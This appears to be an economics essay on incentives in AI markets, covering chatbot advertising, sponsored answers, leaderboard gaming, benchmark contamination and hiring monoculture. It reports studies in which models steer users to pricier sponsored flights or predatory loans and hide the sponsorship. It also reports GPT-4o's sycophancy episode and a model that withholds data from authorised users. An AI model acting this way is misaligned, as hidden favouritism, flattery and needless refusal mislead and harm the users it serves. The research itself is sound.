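| Free, with tilted answers, users notice a third of the loss | 10 | 80 | 5 |

If users notice the whole loss, half of them leave, and the developer does better by keeping its answers neutral. The developer does better by tilting its answers if users notice less than half of the loss. In the last row, users are slightly worse off than they were with the subscription, although they believe they are much better off.

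Users value neutrality but can't observe it, so a developer gets little or no reward from them for providing it. The developer may compete for users on price and speed while favouring advertisers in its answers.

*AI Agents and the Law* gives an example of a loss that a user would probably miss. Someone asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds one seller offering it for $450 and another for $425, and it pays $450 because its company has a deal with the first seller. The purchase follows the instruction, so the user has no obvious reason to complain. A human agent who did this would break the legal duty of loyalty.

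### What happened to search engines

In a 1998 paper describing their search engine, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote that they expected ad-funded search to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their engine's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They said a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They also thought such bias would be hard to detect, because even experts struggle to evaluate search engines.

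Google began selling labelled text ads in 2000 and kept them apart from its ordinary results. In 2012 it started charging American merchants for inclusion in its shopping search, which had been free. Ads and ordinary results remained separate, but in 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission told search companies that the features distinguishing the two had become less noticeable.

The threat of users leaving proved weak. In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The court cited an internal study from 2020 indicating that Google could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue. Brin and Page were therefore right about the incentive, although the bias mostly took a milder form than selling places in the ordinary results.

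### Advertising in AI assistants in late 2026

In 2024 Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a last resort. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan see ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. The company promises that ads do not influence answers, that it will always label ads, and that advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks. At launch it also kept ads away from the topics of health, mental health and politics.

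ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system in which a language model reads the conversation and proposes ads, so a fault in the ad service does not delay the reply. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), says a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" then chooses among them. Such an auction usually multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If one firm bids $4 with a score of 0.5 and another bids $3 with a score of 0.8, the second wins by 2.4 to 2.0. It pays $2.50, the lowest bid that would have matched its rival's weighted bid.

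Relevance gives users some weight in the choice of ad, though relevant ads also earn OpenAI more clicks. The company added payment per click in May. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for results such as sales. This raises the incentive power of advertisers' payments, because OpenAI now earns more when an ad changes what people do.

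ChatGPT's advertising revenue has grown quickly. OpenAI usually reports it as an annualised run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. The rate reached $1 billion in late August. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief put it at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, an unusually busy shopping day. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported in October that more than 100,000 advertisers used the service, up from 20,000 in late August.

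Even so, OpenAI will probably miss its forecast. In April, it expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. If the run rate rose steadily between the reported figures, the year's total can hardly exceed $1.3 billion. A shortfall gives the company a reason to try more profitable formats, and in August it said it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. These need not include sponsored answers, but they could make it harder to keep ads separate from answers.

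*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google put ads in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and expanded to eleven more countries by that December. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reported that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were using people's chat histories to personalise ads. Meta has used conversations with its assistant to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram since December 2025. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads.

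### Auctions that change the answer

ChatGPT's auction selects an ad but does not change the answer. Researchers have also designed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the generated text itself. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2024), by Paul Dütting and colleagues, assumes that each advertiser submits a bid and has a language model that represents its preferred wording. In one version, the auction averages the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by the advertisers' bids. If an airline bids 3 and its model gives "fly" a probability of 0.8, while a resort bids 1 and its model gives "fly" a probability of 0.2, the final probability of "fly" is 0.65.

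Dütting and colleagues proved that a second-price rule can work if a higher bid always moves the text towards what the bidder prefers. Their main application was writing joint advertisements for several firms, so the auction has no term for the interests of someone asking a question.

In 2024 Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken proposed an auction for answers to users' questions. It aims to maximise

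advertisers' total value − τ × distance from the original model's answers

The solution has the same form as the formula in CAGE, the system in which objectives bid for influence over a model's words. Advertisers' values replace the objectives' incentives, and the payment rule gives advertisers a reason to report those values honestly.

The second term protects users only indirectly, because it measures how far the probabilities have moved, not how much the user loses. Suppose the original model would recommend a certain hotel with probability 0.2. Raising that probability to 1 gives a distance of ln 5, or about 1.6, by the usual measure, whether the hotel is $5 or $500 more expensive than the alternative. To protect users directly, an auction would need an estimate of their loss, which advertisers have no reason to supply.

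Good writing can also make an ad harder to recognise. The experiments in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) use a prompt with instructions to answer in three sentences, name the advertiser once, avoid too much advertising, and connect the ad to the answer "very naturally" instead of adding it at the end. The result may read better than an answer followed by an ad, but it lacks the visible boundary between the two that OpenAI promises to keep.

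### Whether models favour sponsors

In experiments on sponsored answers, the model is the agent, and the sponsor influences it through the deployer's instructions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The standing instructions encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model could suggest a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

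In a second test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. The last column of the table shows how often models failed to disclose the sponsorship when they brought up a sponsored alternative.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Mentioned a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 69% |
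| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 favoured sponsors least often of these five models but was the worst at disclosing them, so a test of one behaviour would have predicted the other poorly. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but some models described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had chosen. Grok 4.1 Fast did so about 95% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never.

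Wu and colleagues also varied the site's commission and the user's wealth. Most models took the user's wealth into account, but they responded less consistently to the commission. This fits the distinction between paying a developer and instructing a model, since a larger commission benefits the developer or deployer, who can write stronger instructions, rather than the model.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, even when told to consider only the customer's interests.

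Models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well-off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poorer. Poorer users faced a different risk when the sponsors were lenders. GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory loan in 71% of trials where one was relevant to the user's request.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. On average, the open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% for the open models and zero for the OpenAI models. Asking for a table is easy, but users have to think of it. Maier and colleagues do not expect comparison shopping to solve the problem of harmful products. When told to promote payday lenders, the open models promoted them to a user in financial distress in 96% of trials,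 and the OpenAI models did so in every trial.

These rates depend heavily on details of the test. An early version of the replication gave a rate of 4.7%, far below the figure of about 65% implied by the original results, because the model grading the answers ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. The tested models are also no longer the newest. The large differences between the models are better evidence than any single rate, and they suggest that developers can do much to prevent this behaviour through training.

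### Whether users notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each participant, the researchers calculated what share of the products that person named as promoted were actually sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. The detection score is the average of these shares.

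| How sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Listed first by a neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Promoted by a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Promoted by a chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

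Listing the sponsored books first made little difference to how often people chose them, but persuasion by the chatbot more than doubled it. Labels and a warning reduced that rate by only 5.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Rules that keep sponsors out of the model's instructions therefore seem more valuable than rules that require labels on its recommendations. ChatGPT's ads, as OpenAI describes them, are closer to the second row of the table than to the third.

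The subtle chatbot, which hid its persuasion, sold fewer sponsored books than the open one but still far more than the search engine, and few people noticed the persuasion. The tilted chatbot in the numerical example made the most money under this condition.

The experiment measures the power to steer people better than it measures harm. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books should have been no worse than the others. Participants who had faced persuasion were about as likely as the rest to keep their book instead of taking $1. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. People steered to a flight at twice the price might regret their choice much more.

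A search engine may also be too weak a comparison for a chatbot, because a search engine makes no sales pitch. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) cites two reviews of earlier research that found AI models about as persuasive as people. A chatbot only as persuasive as a good salesperson could still have a large effect, because it can talk to millions of customers who regard it as an adviser.

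### Shadow principals

In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term *shadow principals* for parties that influence an AI agent without its user's knowledge. These may be developers, platforms or advertisers. The user believes that they alone instruct the agent, so the relationship looks like exclusive agency.

In the standard models of common agency, each principal knows the others exist and adjusts its offer to theirs. But a user who doesn't know about a sponsor has no reason to ask for a comparison table, pay for a version without ads or switch to another assistant. Stocker and Lehr add that a better agent may leave its user more exposed, because people come to trust and depend on it.

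They expect advertisers to become more interested in this kind of influence. Advertisers now fund much of the web by paying for human attention. If AI agents read websites and compare products for people, ads on those sites lose value, and advertisers may spend the money on influencing the agents instead. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines an early form of this, in which servers that provide tools to AI agents also serve them ads. The sponsor can then pay the tool's owner, and the model's developer may know no more about the arrangement than the user does.

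Stocker and Lehr warn about such influence but don't estimate how common it is. They also see a possible benefit, since an agent that works for a buyer could compare more offers and switch platforms more easily than a person would. Users who suspect hidden sponsors can protect themselves by trusting every recommendation less. But that reduces the reward for developers whose recommendations are honest, because users can't tell which those are.

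### What advertising pays for

OpenAI argues that ads pay for access to ChatGPT, which more than 1 billion people use each week, and let it offer a better free service. In the numerical example, advertising with neutral answers raised users' net gain from $6.25 million to $36 million. About two fifths of the increase went to the 7 million people who would not have paid for a subscription, and the rest to the 5 million subscribers who no longer had to pay. The example measures value by what people would pay, so it may understate the gain to those who cannot afford a subscription.

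Ad revenue per user is small so far. A run rate of $3 billion comes to about $3 a year for each weekly user, although many of those users see no ads. OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of serving a free user, so outsiders can't tell how much of the free service the ads pay for.

The case also depends on answers staying neutral. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is weak evidence of neutrality, because people who don't notice a bias keep trusting the answers. A better test would be to ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the recommendations. This could reveal sponsors' influence on the free service, but not any bias trained into a model that both kinds of account share.

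## Leaderboards and crowd votes as a shared performance measure

Few buyers can test AI models thoroughly enough to compare them, so many consult a public ranking instead. A shared ranking saves each buyer the cost of its own tests and gives a small firm the same information as a large one. It also changes which attributes the developer has reason to work on.

Suppose ten customers all test a model's accuracy, and each also tests one attribute that the others ignore, such as tone for a newspaper or privacy for a hospital. Each customer's spending responds to its tests with a total strength of 1, split equally between the two. The combined incentive power is then 5 for accuracy and 0.5 for each of the ten other attributes. If all ten customers instead rely only on a public accuracy score, the incentive power rises to 10 for accuracy and falls to zero for the other attributes. Errors in ten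 separate accuracy tests would also partly cancel out, whereas an error in the public score shifts everyone's spending in the same direction.

### Working for a reputation

A developer cares about its ranking even if no contract mentions it, because a high position can attract customers, investors and staff. Economists call such motives *career concerns*. *The economics of career concerns, part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models agents who try to influence the market's view of their future productivity.

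Suppose outsiders can't observe a developer's ability, only a test result that is the sum of its ability, effort and luck. If ability and luck vary equally, outsiders will attribute half of the amount by which a result beats their expectations to ability. One more unit of effort then raises their estimate of the developer's ability by half a unit. Outsiders expect the effort and allow for it, so on average they don't overestimate ability. But a developer that stopped making the effort would look less able than it is, so every developer has to keep it up.

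Suppose outsiders see results on ten tasks that all depend on the same ability. Since they already learn a lot from the other nine results, a unit of improvement on one task raises their estimate of that ability by only 1/11, and the developer has less reason to work hard on any of the tasks. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, which applies the theory to government agencies, finds that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives. The problem is worse if outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is pursuing.

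A developer with thousands of customers resembles an agency with an unclear mission. A public ranking gives the developer one clear target, which should make it work harder. But work on an attribute that outsiders never see doesn't improve its reputation, so the developer puts the extra effort into its score and also shifts some effort away from unmeasured attributes.

### How paired votes become a rating

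The best-known ranking based on users' votes is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which began in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, described the system when it had about 240,000 votes. The team's 2024 slides put the total at over 1.5 million and listed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the developers that used Arena.

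A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a rating and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings. On the usual scale, the higher-rated model wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Arena's software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. A system rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time, and one rated 20 points above should win only 53%. The ratings can also be used to compare systems that voters have never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A should beat C 76% of the time. This works only if preferences are consistent in that way and the recorded votes are a fair sample.

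A vote records which answer someone preferred but not by how much. Suppose one model answers nine questions out of ten slightly more pleasantly than its rival but gives a dangerously wrong answer to the tenth. Even if voters catch every error, the model wins 90% of the votes and gets a rating about 380 points higher. A paying customer might well choose the rival. Arena's voters also need not be customers, so a student who has almost no influence through spending can cast as many votes as a bank's head of technology.

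### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The study found no private models from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and their own submissions had prompted the study.

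The highest of several scores is likely to be a lucky one. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these two scores were within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer that can pick the higher score benefits from such error. LMArena's argument about the size of the benefit was better. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested a much larger gain, but they are hard to rely on. Their paper gives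 about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, and both figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary.

Luck is probably the smaller part of the problem. Private tests also help a developer find the version that voters actually prefer. In a statement on X, quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operator called it "a positive thing" to help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". That is reasonable if voters on Arena want what customers want. But *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Llama 4 model Maverick reached second place with a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get.

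Developers also learn from the prompts that Arena's visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. Arena's operator objected that open models had a share of 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. They disagree mostly about definitions, since the study's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding those with downloadable weights brings it to 38.6%.

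To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of examples and raised Arena's share of the mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena's operator pointed out that an AI model grades ArenaHard, so the result does not establish that human votes would show a gain of that size. A large gain on one kind of test and little elsewhere is what one would expect if training had raised the score by more than it improved the model's general ability.

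Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model tested before release has only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after release. A developer that wants a public score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped using 205 of 243 models and had listed only 47 as retired. But developers may still test several versions anonymously and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to prohibit this unless it published every score.

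### What voters like

Voters tend to prefer longer answers. Arena's researchers estimate how much this affects results by including differences in the two answers' length and formatting in the Bradley–Terry calculation. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length, so an answer one unit longer on the study's standardised scale would win about 56% of votes against an otherwise equal one, an advantage of about 41 rating points. Using more headings had a much smaller effect, about 5 points per unit.

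When the researchers also controlled for emojis and tone, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. If the adjustment is accurate, a developer gains nothing by making answers longer just to win votes. But Arena acknowledges that the evidence is observational. Longer or more cheerful answers may also be better, in which case the adjustment penalises quality. The adjustment also corrects only for features that someone has measured. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

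Agreement with the user is harder to remove in this way, because a program can count words much more easily than it can tell deserved praise from flattery. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

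OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness. The small group of users who tried the new model liked it, and it did well on the standard evaluations. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It finished the release on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April.

The ratings and trials were a form of crowd vote, though not a public ranking, and they misled OpenAI at two stages. In training, the model was the agent and learned to produce answers that users approved of. At release, OpenAI used users' approval to judge whether the update was an improvement, so the release check could not catch what had gone wrong in training. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes a passage saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

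The case doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings, because OpenAI altered several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Users also disagreed about how agreeable a model should be, as the protests over GPT-4o's removal that August showed.

### How a benchmark wears out

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems for comparing models. Unlike a crowd vote, it can have clear right answers, but developers' models may learn those answers. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. Developers widely reported their scores on it until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped and advised others to stop too.

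OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Many of the tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so working code failed. A model that failed only the flawed problems would score about 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

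Some models could do better on the flawed problems because their training data included the answers. OpenAI found that models from three developers, including its own GPT-5.2, could reproduce parts of the original problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning referred to an option described in the software's release notes. The hidden tests required this option, but the problem didn't mention it.

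In the career-concerns model, differences in exposure to the answers act like extra luck in the result. If luck varies three times as much as ability, outsiders should raise their estimate of ability by only a quarter of a unit for each unit of improvement in the score, compared with half a unit when the two vary equally. Buyers who understand this will give the score less weight, so developers will have less reason to chase it, but other buyers will continue to reward developers for a measure that no longer works.

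OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's problems are broken.

Developers have an interest in which benchmarks buyers trust. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's coding agent had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index in June, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records. After the replacement, OpenAI's agent rose from 65 to 76 on the index and overtook one of Anthropic's. Neither agent had changed, but a buyer choosing between them by rank would have switched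 to OpenAI's.

### Grading code as a maintainer would

Even a benchmark with sound tests can leave out much of what customers want. The research group METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 code changes written by AI models. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers accepting only 68% of the human-written changes that projects had actually adopted. Some of the rejected changes did not work, while others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

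The models had only one attempt and could not respond to the maintainers' comments, which a human programmer would normally do. The newest model in the study was also from 2025. The finding is therefore better evidence about the tests than about what current models can do.

The coding company Cognition has tried to measure some of what such tests miss. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks written by the maintainers of 36 projects. For each task, the maintainer lists faults that would be enough to reject a change, and a solution with any of these faults scores zero. Other solutions are scored on further criteria such as readability. A model therefore can't make up for a broken feature with tidy code, as it could under an ordinary weighted average.

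One task was to write a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of longer warnings and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was correct, so it would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the function sent its messages, only the first line of a longer warning would go to the new destination.

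Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is a harder version of FrontierCode with larger tasks and more grounds for rejection. It puts particular weight on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough model fixes both. The scores of five models fell by very different amounts.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
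|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

In September, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the 50.0% score of Cognition's own model, SWE-2, as close to that of the best models. Among the eight models Cognition compared, SWE-2 ranked third on the old version of the benchmark and sixth on the new one. Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition built SWE-2, fell by about as much, so SWE-2 may not have suited the old version unusually well. Cognition deserves credit for publishing the lower score.

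A careful benchmark is expensive to build. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, or over 6,000 hours for the original set. Any buyer can use the published ranking for free, so no single buyer has much reason to fund such a benchmark. Cognition sells coding agents, which gave it a reason to fund FrontierCode but also a stake in the results. It keeps the tasks private so that models cannot learn them, which makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check. The research group Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and its *FrontierCode 1.1* labels FrontierCode "Not enough info".

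### Rankings for safety and honesty

A public score for honesty could help customers who value honesty in a model but cannot measure it. For example, a bank wants an AI agent to admit when it has failed, and a reliable score would let the bank favour models that do. A score for how carefully models treat people who are not customers would have less effect, because the bank may not care about the result. It could still matter if regulators or journalists used it, or if it made a harm easier to trace to a particular company.

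Measuring an attribute also does little if the score has no consequences. Before the sycophancy episode, OpenAI tested its models for deception and false statements, but mostly to track progress, not to decide whether to release a model. Afterwards, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

A combined ranking can have the same weakness. Suppose an index gives capability a weight of 0.9 and honesty a weight of 0.1, and that the same effort could raise a model's capability score by 3 points or its honesty score by 10. Improving capability would add 2.7 points to the index, while improving honesty would add only 1, so the developer puts all its effort into capability even though honesty is part of the score. A minimum standard for honesty, similar to FrontierCode's rule that certain faults give a solution a score of zero, would prevent this, but only until the model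 met the minimum.

Safety scores can also be distorted. A public ranking based only on leaks of private data would favour models that also withhold much from authorised users, as GPT-5.6 Sol does, and would encourage other developers to build models that refuse more.

### Whether large buyers follow public rankings

Large buyers have more reason to run their own tests. Suppose a thorough test costs $50,000 and leads to a choice worth an extra 2% of the buyer's annual spending on AI models. The test pays for itself if the buyer spends more than $2.5 million a year. A firm that spends $100,000 would gain only $2,000, so it is better off using a public ranking. Among businesses in the Ramp data, 1% account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from the group, so most of that revenue may come from buyers that can afford their own tests.

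If buyers choose models using their own tests, public rankings affect developers' revenue less than the attention they get would suggest, and buyers still pay for some of the attributes that a single score leaves out. FrontierCode is one such test. Cognition built it after finding that existing benchmarks missed problems it had met when deploying its own coding agent. But a company that sells coding agents is unusually well placed to write a coding test, and a bank or ministry may find it much harder to test whether a model handles unusual loan files or citizens' letters well.

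Spending records can't show whether large buyers rely on their own tests, because they don't include what a buyer consulted before choosing. Changes in spending after a ranking is corrected would be more informative. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro, the order of the coding agents changed although the agents did not. If small firms then moved their spending to OpenAI's agent from the one it overtook, and large firms did not, that would be good evidence that large buyers rely on their own tests.

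## The same gaps in every deployment of a shared model

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who applies to all ten has a one in ten billion chance of being rejected by all of them. If they all use one model that gives the same decision on an applicant every time, the chance is one in ten. The applicant gets one wrongful rejection on average either way, but with the shared model, nine good applicants in ten get none and the tenth is rejected by all ten employers.

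Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop and can lose its whole harvest to one disease. Independence between employers' mistakes is another unrewarded attribute. An employer wants few mistakes on its own vacancies, but it loses nothing extra when other employers also reject the people it wrongly turns down. Applicants would value independence, but they don't pay for the model.

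### How a better shared tool can make its users worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can harm employers too. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor, which gives all its customers the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

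Suppose there are three candidates, one worth 120 to either firm and two worth nothing. A firm's own ranking puts the good candidate first with probability 2/3, and the vendor's ranking does so with probability 4/5. When a ranking is wrong, the good candidate is equally likely to be second or third. The table shows a firm's average gain.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the vendor's ranking |
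|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 55 | 49 |
| Firm uses the vendor's ranking | 65 | 54 |

A firm gains by using the vendor whatever its rival does, so both firms use it, and each ends up with 54 instead of 55. When the firms make their own rankings, the second to hire reassesses the people the first passed over, but when they share a list, a good candidate ranked at the bottom is at the bottom for both firms.

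Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen however accurate the firms' own rankings are, if two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people first, the first name on either list must be better on average than the second name on that list. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. The theorem shows only that some shared ranking more accurate than the firms' own would do harm, not that every such ranking would. In the example, both firms gain from sharing if the vendor puts the good candidate first more than five times in six.

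The loss to the firms may also be small, as it is here. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the total loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. There is more evidence for the separate concern that particular people get rejected everywhere.

### Applicants whom every system rejects

Early studies tested whether systems with common parts fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data made this more likely, but its results for systems built on the same foundation model were mixed. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found the same pattern in several kinds of deployed commercial systems. Improving the systems mostly did not reduce the overlap in failures. Cases that human experts got wrong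 were also harder for the systems, but this explained only part of the overlap.

The largest study of real applicants is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games. Pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 jobs. Very few people applied to different employers that shared a model, but the models drew on mostly the same games, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

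On average, the models advised against 41.8% of applications. If each job had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% of those who applied for four jobs and about 0.02% of those who applied for ten would have been rejected every time. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. Bommasani and colleagues also ran a sample of applicants through 495 of the models, and at least 52 models recommended each person. But applicants would have needed to apply for 25 suitable jobs to reduce the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

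Some of this overlap would exist without a shared vendor, because some applicants are weaker candidates for most jobs. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which 108 large American firms received 83,000 fictional applications and rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions. That comparison is less informative than it looks, because the experimenters made the fictional applicants equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would make separate employers agree.

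### Whether different developers' models make different mistakes

An employer that chooses a different developer from its competitors may still have some of these problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

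Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using randomly chosen language models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had instead picked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% would have got none. A few applicants may have deserved no interviews because their résumés were poor fits for every job.

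*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines where such similarities arise by comparing ten open models from ten developers before and after *post-training*, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Each model repeatedly chose which of two applicants to call for an interview. Post-training raised the share of applicants rejected by all ten models from 5.6% to 17.3%.

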